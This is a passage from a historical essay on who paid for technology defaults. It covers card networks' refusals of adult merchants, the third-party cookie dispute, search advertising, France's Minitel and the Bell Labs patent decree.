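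On July 9, 2026, another judge let claims under a federal trafficking law and California's unfair competition law go ahead but permanently dismissed the claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek, according to Payments Dive. Visa also faces 14 related cases. No court has found it liable, but it has spent five years defending itself over one merchant, which helps explain why card companies are cautious about similar merchants.

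### AI image sites, Steam and Itch.io

In May 2025 card companies' rules affected Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, told LA Weekly that the site's payment processor no longer wanted to support AI-generated explicit content. Civitai decided to keep the material and look for a processor that specialized in risky merchants. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the old processor had left a day earlier than agreed, and promised cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week.

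Civitai did ban models designed to imitate real people that month, citing both payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had made pornography of women without their consent with these models. A rival, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. Larger AI companies have mostly stayed out of this market, and OpenAI shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

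A payment processor that objects to a small part of a shop's sales can threaten all of them. In July 2025 Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its processors, card networks or banks, and then removed many sex games. Most of the removed games identified in 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* had themes such as incest. Valve explained that losing a payment method would stop customers from buying its other games too.

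Itch.io, a much smaller shop for independent games, hid most of its adult games from search the same month and deleted some. It later began listing the free adult games again. An interviewee in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* thought losing its payment processors would have destroyed the site. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, had been pressing the payment companies to act.

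Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that its processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). That rule covers patently offensive material that lacks serious artistic value, and anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* points out that the games were legal in the United States.

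Both companies may have been telling the truth. Mastercard can penalize an acquirer for a merchant's violation. The acquirer then has to guess what Mastercard would object to, and has little to gain from defending a game about incest.

### The objection from due process

A game developer whose work disappears this way gets no hearing or published decision and has no obvious way to appeal. Valve asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard dealt only with the banks and processors. Valve didn't answer when 404 Media asked where developers could read the processors' rules.

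The refusals also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, says in 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the industry workers and businesses in a survey. A trade group's survey may overrepresent people with complaints. The American Civil Liberties Union has also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers.

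The US Constitution restricts censorship by the government but not by private companies. Officials can get around that limit by pressuring payment companies. In 2015, a sheriff near Chicago urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a site with many ads for sex, and they did so within days. A federal appeals court ruled that his threats violated the site's right to free speech. But when companies cut off a site on their own initiative or to please campaigners, US courts have much weaker grounds to object.

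The best argument for the card companies' power is that they can act quickly. Visa and Mastercard acted on Pornhub within a week, while Fleitas's lawsuit was still at an early stage after five years. People in videos posted without their consent needed the videos removed quickly. This argument is strong for videos of real victims but much weaker for legal games with fictional content.

US officials are now pressing payment companies both to stop refusing lawful customers and to keep risky ones out. In March 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about customers who had lost services over their political or religious views. He warned Visa that it could break the law if it refused customers in ways that contradicted its own terms, or tolerated such refusals by its member banks (FTC, 2026). He didn't mention adult content, although the presidential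 order he cited also protects "lawful business activities". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that federal authorities have also made financial companies "gatekeepers" who must keep bad actors out. In September the FTC barred a processor, Humboldt, from serving high-risk merchants as part of a $12 million settlement (PYMNTS, 2026).

Florida's attorney general wants payment firms to refuse more business. In 2025 he sued the adult billing firm Segpay and two companies that he accused of exposing minors to pornography, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025). In June 2026 he ordered Visa, Mastercard and American Express to stop handling bets for unlicensed foreign sites, according to Payment Expert (2026). His later lawsuits against the online casino companies Stake and VGW Games also named five payment firms, according to The Paypers' *Florida AG sues payments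 processors tied to sweepstakes casinos*.

### What lasted

Pornography and gambling contributed little to the payment technology itself. Mail-order companies took card numbers by telephone before the Web existed, and in 1974 Congress gave American cardholders the right to dispute a bill. Airlines and bookshops adopted the same methods online without relying on demand from gamblers.

The intermediaries' power to refuse is the better example of a lasting default. GAO's report documents why banks wanted the gambling blocks, and Mastercard's 2021 requirements name adult sites. Comparison with other merchants also supports this, since a bookshop doesn't need its acquirer to certify how it checks its authors' ages. The power has also outlasted its original purpose. Online betting is now legal in many US states, while card companies have applied similar controls to games and AI models. As early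 as December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut off donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US diplomatic messages and did not sell pornography or gambling.

This default is unusual, though, because the paying customers didn't want it. Gamblers and buyers of pornography wanted privacy and payments that went through. Banks, networks and governments built the controls in response to the risks that came with that money. Networks could always turn merchants away, but dealing with pornography and gambling led them to develop the codes, contracts and habits for refusing whole categories of business.

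Companies now also use cards to check age. The US Communications Decency Act of 1996 offered adult sites a legal defense if they required a credit card, and the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law a year later. In September 2026 Steam was asking Australians to prove they were adults by linking a credit card, which millions of them don't have (Plunkett, 2026, *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*).

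Refusal rarely closes a large site, but it makes payment slower and more expensive. Banxta, a commercial comparison site, checked the published rules of 138 banks and payment firms in October 2026 for *Business accounts for adult companies* (2026). Of these, 58 excluded adult businesses, nine accepted them with conditions, and 68 had no published rule.

Cryptocurrency lets performers avoid the card networks, but they still depend on intermediaries that can refuse them. Pornhub pays some performers in stablecoins, digital coins whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar. In April 2026 it announced a switch from Tether to USD Coin, partly because USD Coin complied with EU rules, according to *Pornhub Shifts to USD Coin for Creator Payments, Leaving Tether Behind* (Miller, 2026). The companies behind both coins can freeze a user's balance.

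## Advertising and the design of the web

Anyone with a receiver could listen to American radio in the 1920s for free, so stations had to find another way to earn money, as websites would in the 1990s. In 1922 the New York station WEAF began selling airtime, and by the 1930s sponsors were paying for most popular programs. Their advertising agencies often produced the shows, and soap makers paid for so many daytime serials that people called them soap operas. The government helped the sponsors. *Profit over Privacy* (2021), by the media scholar Matthew Crain, describes how the Federal Radio Commission took many public and nonprofit stations off the air and gave large companies exclusive licenses for free.

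Radio sponsors couldn't count listeners directly, so from 1930 they relied on estimates from researchers who telephoned households to ask what people had heard. A website's server handles every page request, so it can keep its own count. When AT&T ran the first banner ad, on the magazine site HotWired in 1994, it could also see how many people clicked, as Kant (2021) notes in *A History of the Data-Tracked User*. But it couldn't tell whether two visits came from the same person.

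### How a cookie links two websites

Servers on the early Web treated each request as unrelated to any earlier one, so an online shop couldn't keep track of a customer's cart. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, designed the cookie to solve this. *The Magic Cookie, Longtime Enabler Of Ad Tech, Dies At 30*, an article in the trade publication AdExchanger, says Netscape's e-commerce team wanted a shopping cart for the telephone company MCI.

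A cookie is a short piece of text that a server sends to a browser to store. When someone first opens a page on an online shop's site, the server sends an extra line with the page, such as "Set-Cookie: id=7041". The browser stores the text along with the name of the site that sent it. Each time the browser requests another page from the shop, it adds the line "Cookie: id=7041", and the server looks up that number in its database to find the customer's cart. The browser doesn't send the shop's cookie to unrelated sites.

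Montulli intended that last rule to prevent tracking. He had considered giving each browser a single number that every site could read, but rejected the idea as a privacy nightmare, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2001).

The rule has a gap, because a page can include pieces from several servers. Suppose a news site leaves a space for an advertising company to fill. The browser requests the ad's image from the company's server, which sends back the image and its own cookie, containing, say, the number 52. The request normally includes the address of the page where the ad appears, so the company can record that browser 52 opened a particular news story.

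The next day the same person reads about diabetes on a health site that uses the same advertising company. The browser requests another image from the company's server. Since it already has a cookie from that server, it sends back the number 52 with the address of the diabetes page. The company adds this page to the record it started the day before. The company doesn't know the reader's name, but can learn it if the reader registers with a site that passes the name on.

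This is called a third-party cookie because it comes from a company other than the one whose site the user chose to visit. In December 1995, the Dutch computer scientist Koen Holtman wrote to other engineers that "someone is bound to try this trick."

### The dispute over RFC 2109

Holtman was writing to a small group in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open organization that sets the internet's technical standards. The group wanted to turn Netscape's loose description of cookies into a proper standard. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, and Montulli was a member. Kristol had proposed a simpler method, in which a browser returned the stored data only to the exact server that had sent it. But Netscape's browser already dominated the market, so the group decided to start from Netscape's cookies.

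By February 1996 the members considered third-party cookies a serious threat to privacy. They knew little about the new advertising networks, which placed ads on many sites at once. Holtman had worked out the danger in theory and persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would object. The group's draft required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, though they could offer a setting to allow them.

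The draft was essentially complete by July 1996, but the IETF took until February 1997 to publish it as RFC 2109. By then, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had become a serious competitor to Netscape, and advertising networks had become common. The best known network, DoubleClick, had issued more than 40 million cookies in just over a year of operation, according to *DoubleClick Tries to Force Hand into Cookie Jar* (Coale, 1997).

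DoubleClick's chief technology officer, Dwight Merriman, told the IETF that turning third-party cookies off by default was basically the same as banning them, because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Other members replied that ad networks could still show ads, but couldn't choose which ones to show by tracking people from site to site. After 69 messages in a week, the chairman asked everyone to stop. A compromise called "certified cookies" never caught on. Under it, outside auditors would have checked how a company used its cookies, and browsers would have accepted or rejected them on that basis.

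Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default, though Netscape added a setting to block them and Microsoft later offered some controls. A revised standard in October 2000 kept the rule against this default, but both companies largely ignored it. Kristol said that nobody polices compliance with Internet standards.

Kristol attributed the browser makers' choice to money. Both companies gave browsers away to win users and sold server software to the businesses that ran websites. Those businesses wanted advertising, and most advertising networks wanted to target it. In *Lou Montulli, the Man Who Invented the Browser Cookie* (Kihn, 2019), Montulli said that many companies also paid for Netscape's browser and that Netscape came to depend on the income. But companies buying browsers for their staff had no particular reason to object to third-party cookies.

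Montulli himself decided in 1996 to leave third-party cookies on, and called the decision "agonizing". AdExchanger gives three reasons:

- Browsers list the sites that set cookies, so users can see who is tracking them.
- Users can turn the cookies off.
- Without cookies, engineers would turn to fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its settings and other characteristics and is much harder to see or block.

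The first two reasons assume that people look at their settings. In 2001 the web measurement company WebSideStory found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views, which suggests that Merriman was right about defaults. The fear behind the third reason was reasonable, but leaving cookies on didn't prevent fingerprinting. Kant cites a 2013 study that found commercial trackers using it while most browsers still accepted third-party cookies.

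Montulli has also called third-party cookies "the best possible error", because only a large and very public company can exploit them, and such a company has to avoid scandal. What DoubleClick did next gives his argument some support. In 1999 it announced that it had bought Abacus Direct, which held records of the buying habits of 88 million catalog shoppers, and that it planned to combine some of those records with its online data. It dropped the plan after a public outcry and a federal inquiry.

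### Search advertising and the price of a click

In 1998 two Stanford graduate students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a paper about their new search engine, Google. Public agencies, including the National Science Foundation and DARPA, helped pay for the research. In an appendix, Brin and Page warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased toward advertisers and against the people searching. Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which Google's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine would have had trouble justifying that result to phone companies that bought ads from it. Brin and Page also thought that the better a search engine was, the fewer ads people would need to find what they wanted.

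Google began selling ads in 2000. An earlier company, GoTo, had auctioned places in its search results and charged advertisers only when someone clicked. In 2002, Google adopted a version of this system that also accounted for how often people clicked on each ad.

Suppose two advertisers want the top position for the same search. One bids $2 a click, and one in a hundred people who see its ad click on it. The other bids $1, and three in a hundred click.

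| | First advertiser | Second advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2 | $1 |
| Clicks per 100 displays | 1 | 3 |
| Bid × clicks | $2 | $3 |

The second advertiser wins and pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the other, which is $2 ÷ 3, or about 67 cents. An ad that nobody clicks earns Google nothing, however high the bid, so Google has a strong incentive to predict and encourage clicks. In 2014 a Google executive said that testing shades of blue for the links in its ads had brought in an extra $200 million a year.

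Search advertising doesn't require a record of anyone's past activity, because a person who searches for campsites near Yellowstone is probably interested in them. Crain reports that search quickly grew to more than 40% of spending on web advertising in the early 2000s, while targeted banners fell from over half to around 30%. DoubleClick was sold in 2005 for $1.1 billion, about a tenth of its peak value. Google, which had gone public a year earlier, was then worth over $100 billion.

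Google then took up tracking too. Search had stopped gaining share of the advertising market, investors wanted growth, and Facebook was building a business on personal profiles. In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion, outbidding Microsoft and Yahoo. In March 2009, a year after completing the purchase, it began choosing ads on YouTube and partner sites based on the kinds of pages a browser had visited. This was on by default. Asked why users didn't have to opt in, a spokesperson said that requiring this "goes against the economic model of the internet".

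Brin and Page's warning came partly true. Google labels its ads and says that advertisers can't buy a better place in the ordinary results. But in 2013 it removed the colored background that had set the ads apart, and in 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service, where merchants paid for placement, over rival services. Advertisers didn't always benefit, either. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and had been able to raise the price of text ads without losing customers. The bias seems to have favored Google at least as much as its advertisers, and the same could happen with ChatGPT, which now carries ads too.

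### European consent rules

The European Union tried to change the default by law. A 2009 directive required websites to get consent before storing cookies that weren't strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a stricter standard for consent from May 2018, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box didn't count as consent.

These rules had some effect. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, reported that European news sites loaded less material from social networks and content-recommendation companies after the GDPR took effect. Major news sites in seven countries had averaged 81 third-party cookies per page, compared with 12 on other popular sites.

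But the law applied to websites and did not change the browser's default. RFC 2109 would have settled the question in two companies' browsers, whereas the European rules made millions of sites ask separately. Most used a pop-up banner, and many made it easier to accept cookies than to refuse them. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for this in January 2022. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state their choice once, in the browser, where Kristol's group had put the decision.

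### Safari, Firefox and Apple's tracking prompt

From its release in 2003, Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies from sites the user had never visited. It added stronger protection in September 2017 and began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Clearcode, which builds advertising software, explains that Apple could be strict because its revenue didn't depend on advertising.

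In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion from its advertising revenue, mostly to be the default search engine in Safari. Search ads work without third-party cookies, so Apple could block those cookies and keep the income.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, was in a similar position. In 2013 it planned to copy Safari's original rule, then delayed. Eich (2013) explained in *C is for Cookie* that the rule wrongly blocked cookies from a company's second web address if the user had never visited that address directly, but allowed tracking by any site the user had opened once, even by accidentally clicking an ad. Linux Magazine's *Cookies and Cream* pointed out that Mozilla received around $300 million a year from Google, but the columnist doubted that Google was behind the delay. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, while still taking Google's money.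 This fits the columnist's view but doesn't rule out that the money slowed Mozilla down.

Apple went further on phones in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, apps could read an advertising number on each phone unless its owner turned this off. Early figures from the analytics company Flurry suggested that a quarter of users or fewer agreed to tracking. Facebook's owner, Meta, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

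Meta's total revenue fell by only 1% that year and then grew by 16% in 2023. Tracking was clearly worth a lot to Meta, but its advertising business could survive with much less of it, as Kristol's group had argued about web advertising in 1997. Apple also had a commercial interest, since it sells ads in its App Store. In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had introduced the prompt.

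### Google's abandoned plan

By 2020 Chrome was the only major browser that still accepted third-party cookies from known trackers by default, and roughly two-thirds of the world's web users used it. In January of that year Google said it would stop supporting third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. It planned to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, which would keep the record of a person's interests in the browser. One of these tools, Topics, would tell advertisers a few of the person's broad interests, such as sports or cars, but not which pages the person had visited.

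Google's competitors objected that they would lose the cookies while Google kept its own data from search, YouTube and user accounts. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), shared this concern. In February 2022 Google promised the CMA that it would develop the tools under supervision and not favor its own advertising business. Google repeatedly postponed removing the cookies, the last time to early 2025 (Fortune, 2024). In July 2024 it said it would ask users to choose instead. It dropped that plan in April 2025 and retired most of the replacement tools in October. The CMA then released Google from its promises, although all 15 respondents to its consultation opposed this.

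The CMA had good evidence that removing third-party cookies would hurt Google's rivals, though it never told Google to keep them. Its tests found that publishers earned materially less with the new tools than with cookies. A privacy regulator looking only at tracking would probably have welcomed the removal. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the Web, still called for it in *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed*. It asked for purpose-built replacements for features that depended on the cookies, and for evidence that any general replacement wouldn't recreate the same problems.

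Third-party cookies remain in Chrome in 2026 with no date for their removal, and websites in Europe still need consent to use them, according to Secure Privacy's *Google Killed Privacy Sandbox*. AdExchanger's mock obituary for the cookie had given 2024 as the year of its death.

### Did users leave the Web any other choice?

Crain argues that nothing about the Web made tracking inevitable. In his account, the US government decided that private companies should lead the internet's development and set almost no rules for the data they collected. Companies like DoubleClick then built their networks while investors covered their losses, and start-ups funded by the same investment boom bought many of the ads. When privacy groups asked Congress in the late 1990s to require consent, the industry successfully lobbied for self-regulation.

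Courts and regulators also left the industry alone. In 2001 a federal judge dismissed a privacy case against DoubleClick, reasoning that the websites were the users of the service and could consent to the tracking themselves. When the Federal Trade Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick by four votes to one, it said the privacy concerns applied to the whole market, not just to the two companies.

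Early failures to charge for content on the Web don't show what people would have done if paying had been easy, although the usual defense of advertising is that somebody had to pay for the Web and its users wouldn't. Montulli told Kihn that, "like it or not, if you want to see content for free," you have to accept ads. But the Web had no built-in payment method, which made it hard to charge a few cents for an article. The online magazine Slate tried charging $19.95 a year in 1998 and gave up within a year. The Wall Street Journal did sell subscriptions, but its readers needed financial news for their work, and their employers often paid.

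Even if users had refused to pay anything, that would explain the ads but not the tracking. Google, like newspapers and radio before it, made a fortune from ads that didn't depend on tracking. How much of the Web's income came from tracking matters for Crain's argument, and estimates differ widely. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled third-party cookies for some visitors, and large publishers earned 52% less from them on average. The same year, the economists Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti estimated from one media company's data that a cookie raised the income from an ad by only about 4%. An ad space that earns $10 with cookies would earn about $4.80 without them by Google's estimate and $9.60 by theirs.

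Google had an interest in a high estimate of the loss. Advertisers in its experiment could also move their money to visitors who still had cookies, which would make the loss look larger than it would be if everyone lost them. But Google noted that it hadn't counted advertisers who might leave the Web altogether.

Crain is therefore more convincing about tracking, but his critics are more convincing about advertising. A 1999 law requiring consent to tracking would probably have left the Web with ads but somewhat less money. Even Montulli told the magazine Worth that he was "starting to believe that the trade-off is not worth it", because of what the need for clicks had done to journalism.

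### The three tests

Advertisers' needs don't explain the cookie itself. Netscape's first description of it covers shopping and identifying visitors, and Montulli denies that he designed it for advertising. The decision to accept third-party cookies is better documented, but the evidence dates from after Montulli made it in 1996. The IETF's mailing lists preserve advertising companies' objections from 1997, and Montulli gave his reasons in later interviews. This evidence shows that advertisers defended the default, but it doesn't show that they created it.

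Designers who didn't need to please advertisers usually favored restricting third-party cookies. Kristol's group wanted them off, and Apple restricted them from Safari's first release. Google, which depended most on advertising, kept them on the longest. Microsoft fits this pattern less well, because it earned very little from advertising in 1996 but still followed Netscape in allowing them. It may have been protecting its server customers, as Kristol believed, or making sure that existing websites worked.

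Nobody can properly apply the third test yet, because advertisers are still paying. The closest case followed the dot-com crash of 2000, when two-thirds of DoubleClick's clients went bankrupt or cut their advertising budgets. Browsers kept accepting third-party cookies, and DoubleClick delivered more targeted banners in both 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash. But web advertising was growing strongly again by 2003, so the default of accepting these cookies was never tested for long without advertisers' money.

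## What happened where someone else paid

By the late 1980s, millions of French people were checking bank accounts, booking trains and chatting through a terminal called the Minitel, several years before the Web. France's state telephone authority paid for it, rather than a defense agency or advertisers, so we can compare its design with the Web's to check how much the American payers mattered. Telephone revenue paid for the transistor at Bell Labs, so we can use that case to check how much defense money mattered.

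### Free terminals and a shared phone bill

In 1974 only 12% of French homes had a telephone. The telephone authority planned to add 14 million lines in seven years, and a 1978 report to the president proposed offering computer services over the new network. But people wouldn't want terminals until there were services to use on them, and those services wouldn't be created until the network had users. The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) describes how the authority tackled both problems at once.

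To attract users, the authority gave away about 5 million terminals between 1983 and 1991. Each had a small black-and-white screen and a keyboard, and plugged into the telephone line. The government paid about 1,000 francs ($140) per terminal, according to Hart (1988) in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*. The first service was an electronic phone book, and the authority announced that it would stop printing the paper one.

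To attract services, the authority offered to bill their users for them. A caller dialed a number such as 3615 and typed the name of a service. The billing system, called Kiosque after the French newsstands, charged by the minute and added the total to the caller's phone bill. The authority kept about 30% and passed the rest to the service's owner.

Services on 3615 cost about 50 to 75 francs an hour. At 60 francs, the authority earned 18 francs an hour, so it recovered the cost of a terminal after about 56 hours of such calls. In 1987 the average terminal was used for about ten hours on 3615. At that rate, recovering the cost would take more than five years, compared with the four or five officials had forecast. Until then, income from ordinary telephone calls covered the cost, so France's telephone customers paid first, whether or not they wanted a Minitel.

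Backing from a state telephone authority wasn't enough to make such a network succeed. Britain's Post Office launched a similar service, Prestel, in 1979, which peaked at about 95,500 terminals. Its users had to pay for their equipment, and the Post Office kept all the content on its own computers. West Germany's service also stored content centrally. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, France let each company run its own machine, with whatever hardware and software it liked. By 1989 France had 5 million terminals and more than 12,000 services.

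### How much of the traffic was sexual

American Heritage reports Coopersmith's estimate that sexual services made up between a third and a half of all early Minitel traffic. The OECD's figures support this only for consumer use. In 1987 people spent 2 million hours a month on the chat services known as "personals", close to half of all consumer use. In 1988 these services took up 34.6% of consumers' time, excluding the electronic phone book, but only 19% of all traffic. By 1992 these shares had fallen to 26.9% and 15.2%.

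Hart gives a very different picture of the mid-1980s, with roughly 40% of traffic going to banking or financial data and 20% to news. His figures came from a sales presentation aimed at Americans, so they may understate sexual chat.

The government hadn't planned for any of this. Gérard Longuet, the telecommunications minister, called it immoral to spend billions of public money so that a few chat services could get rich. But the telephone authority was taking a share of their income. The authority responded with a code of conduct, a committee for disputes over access numbers, and different prices for different groups of services. Many employers blocked 3615 on office terminals, which helped cut monthly calls to those services from 70.6 million to 52 million during 1987.

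Charging by the minute also gave services a reason to keep callers connected. At one franc a minute, a service that answered a question in two minutes earned its owner 1.40 francs, while one that took six minutes earned 4.20. Chat companies paid *animatrices*, often young men posing as women, to keep callers typing, and some used software to do the same. The OECD thought the billing system generally rewarded slow and complicated services. But the average call fell from about 5.5 minutes in 1990 to 4.3 in 1997, so callers seem to have resisted staying on longer. Websites that sell advertising have a similar reason to hold people's attention, but the Minitel example shows that the problem can arise without advertisers.

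### Which defaults differed from the Web's

Minitel differed most clearly from the Web in how people paid. A Minitel service could charge a stranger two francs without taking a card number or risking a chargeback, whereas the Web's designers left payment to others. IEEE Spectrum credits the billing system with keeping Minitel relatively free of advertising, although its sex services advertised heavily on television and billboards. Two similar services in the United States, Viewtron and Gateway, closed because advertisers weren't interested enough. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel. In the United States, which had more than four times as many people, 800,000 households bought something over the internet.

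Privacy from sellers was also the default. The network hid callers' identities from the services, and the phone bill didn't list which services a person had used. In late 1984 engineers added a feature that saved the last page a user had visited, much as a cookie can. Newspapers, which saw Minitel as a competitor, warned of Big Brother, and people returned about 3,000 terminals. That was well under 1% of those in use, but the authority soon dropped the feature. It had no advertising income to lose, unlike the companies that fought the restrictions on third-party cookies in 1997.

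This privacy didn't extend to the state, because the billing system required all connections to pass through the public network. It also meant officials had to approve each service's computer. After the press lobbied them, officials at first let only established publishers use Kiosque billing, so entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify.

The power to refuse therefore existed on Minitel as well as in American card payments. It seems to come from controlling how money is collected, regardless of who paid for the network. But Minitel's administrators had to follow due process before excluding a service, and a service could sue them if they acted arbitrarily. The game developers who lost sales on Steam in 2025 had no comparable right against Mastercard.

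Minitel changed slowly because one authority had handed out millions of nearly identical terminals. The terminals loaded pages slowly, couldn't save information and had no links to click, and improving them meant replacing them. Use peaked at about 90 million hours in 1993 and had fallen only to 83 million by 1997, when the Web was spreading quickly elsewhere. Many French service companies wanted to keep Minitel because of its payment system. The authority shut the network down in 2012.

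Minitel may have delayed the internet in France, but figures on computer ownership don't show that it did. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned in 1997 that Minitel could hold back newer technology in the country. In 1995, 14.3% of French homes had a personal computer, compared with 25.5% of American homes. But France was already behind the United States in 1990, and the share was 14% in Italy and 12% in Spain, neither of which had a popular network like Minitel.

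Few of Minitel's defaults lasted beyond it. The telephone authority offered Kiosque billing on the internet in 1996, but the system never became a standard there. App stores now collect payments and keep a share in much the same way, and IEEE Spectrum calls their model "little more than a privatized version" of Kiosque. Apple may not have copied Kiosque, since anyone who handles payments for small sellers might arrive at the same arrangement.

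### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

American telephone customers paid for the transistor in much the same way. In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Regulators let the company earn a set return, so it had little reason to cut its research budget. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, also did basic research, because its managers couldn't tell which part of science would improve the telephone. Three Bell Labs physicists built the first working transistor in 1947.

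The transistor was a small, reliable replacement for the vacuum tubes that amplified and switched electric signals. A telephone company needed such devices in large numbers, which helps explain why Bell paid to look for one. But nothing in the design tied it to telephones, and its early buyers included makers of hearing aids and portable radios. Bell's needs had little effect on what others could do with it.

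Access to the patents depended more on the Justice Department. In 1949 it sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, lobbied against a breakup. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents without charge. These made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

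*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures how much other companies built on Bell's patents by counting their citations, since a patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. It compares 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners that came from the same years and technical fields and had the same number of citations up to 1949.

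| Citations per 100 patents per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
| Comparison patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |

Both groups received fewer citations as their patents aged, but the decline was smaller for Bell's by 2 citations per 100 patents. Without the decree, Bell's patents would have received about 11.5 citations per 100 instead of 13.5, so the decree increased citations by 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the true increase could be from about 7% to 28%. The later period starts in 1955 because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, so companies could expect it.

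The method assumes that the two groups would have continued on similar paths without the decree, as they had from 1949 to 1954. The researchers also checked four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, that already had access to Bell's patents. These companies didn't cite those patents any more than before, so a general surge of interest in Bell's fields is an unlikely explanation.

Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a free patent was of little use to a rival without customers. Bell moved its research toward telecommunications, the only business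 the decree allowed it, so the Justice Department changed the direction of research it hadn't paid for.

Companies could already license the transistor before the decree that often gets credit for releasing it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) dates the transistor's release to 1952, when Bell offered companies the patents on standard terms, for a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell also ran a nine-day course on making transistors. More than 30 companies bought licenses. Jack Kilby, who later built the first integrated circuit, took the course, and Sony bought a license in 1953 for its radios.

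New patents that built on the transistor jumped after 1952, but a later cut in royalties brought no further increase. Clear terms and practical teaching seem to have mattered more than the price. The lawsuit may still have contributed, because observers thought Bell was being generous to appease the government. Bell's engineers also wanted to learn from other companies' improvements.

Bell is a useful comparison for the transistor's invention but a poor one for what followed. The Defense Department helped keep the company from being broken up, and Bell's first meeting on the technology, in 1951, was for military users and their suppliers.

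### Statistical studies of defense research

Economists have also used data on many industries and firms to test the effects of defense money. This is difficult mainly because governments may fund industries that are already growing, where private research would have risen anyway. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) address this by using changes in military research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. They predict how much defense research money each industry should receive and check whether its private research spending changes with the predicted amount.

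A study of industries across OECD countries and of French companies found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington, reported 4.3% from a version of the same study, so the exact figure depends on how the statistical model is set up. The study also found that productivity rose and that companies in the same industry abroad spent more on research.

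The dollar effect of these percentages depends on how much an industry spends of its own money relative to what it gets from the government. If an industry gets $100 million from the government and spends $400 million of its own, another $10 million of public money would bring in $20 million to $24 million of private money. If the industry spent only $50 million of its own, the same $10 million would bring in at most $3 million.

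In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) studied a large burst of US government spending during the Second World War, when the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar and other urgent problems. They used records of all the inventions the office funded to see what happened afterwards in the places and fields that had received the most money. Those places became centers of technology, with more new high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the fields the office had funded. However, the office didn't hand out contracts at random, and places with strong laboratories might have grown faster anyway.

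A third study compares two ways of asking for research. The US Air Force gives small companies research awards through the Small Business Innovation Research program. Its traditional calls specify what it wants. One call, cited in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added open calls, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

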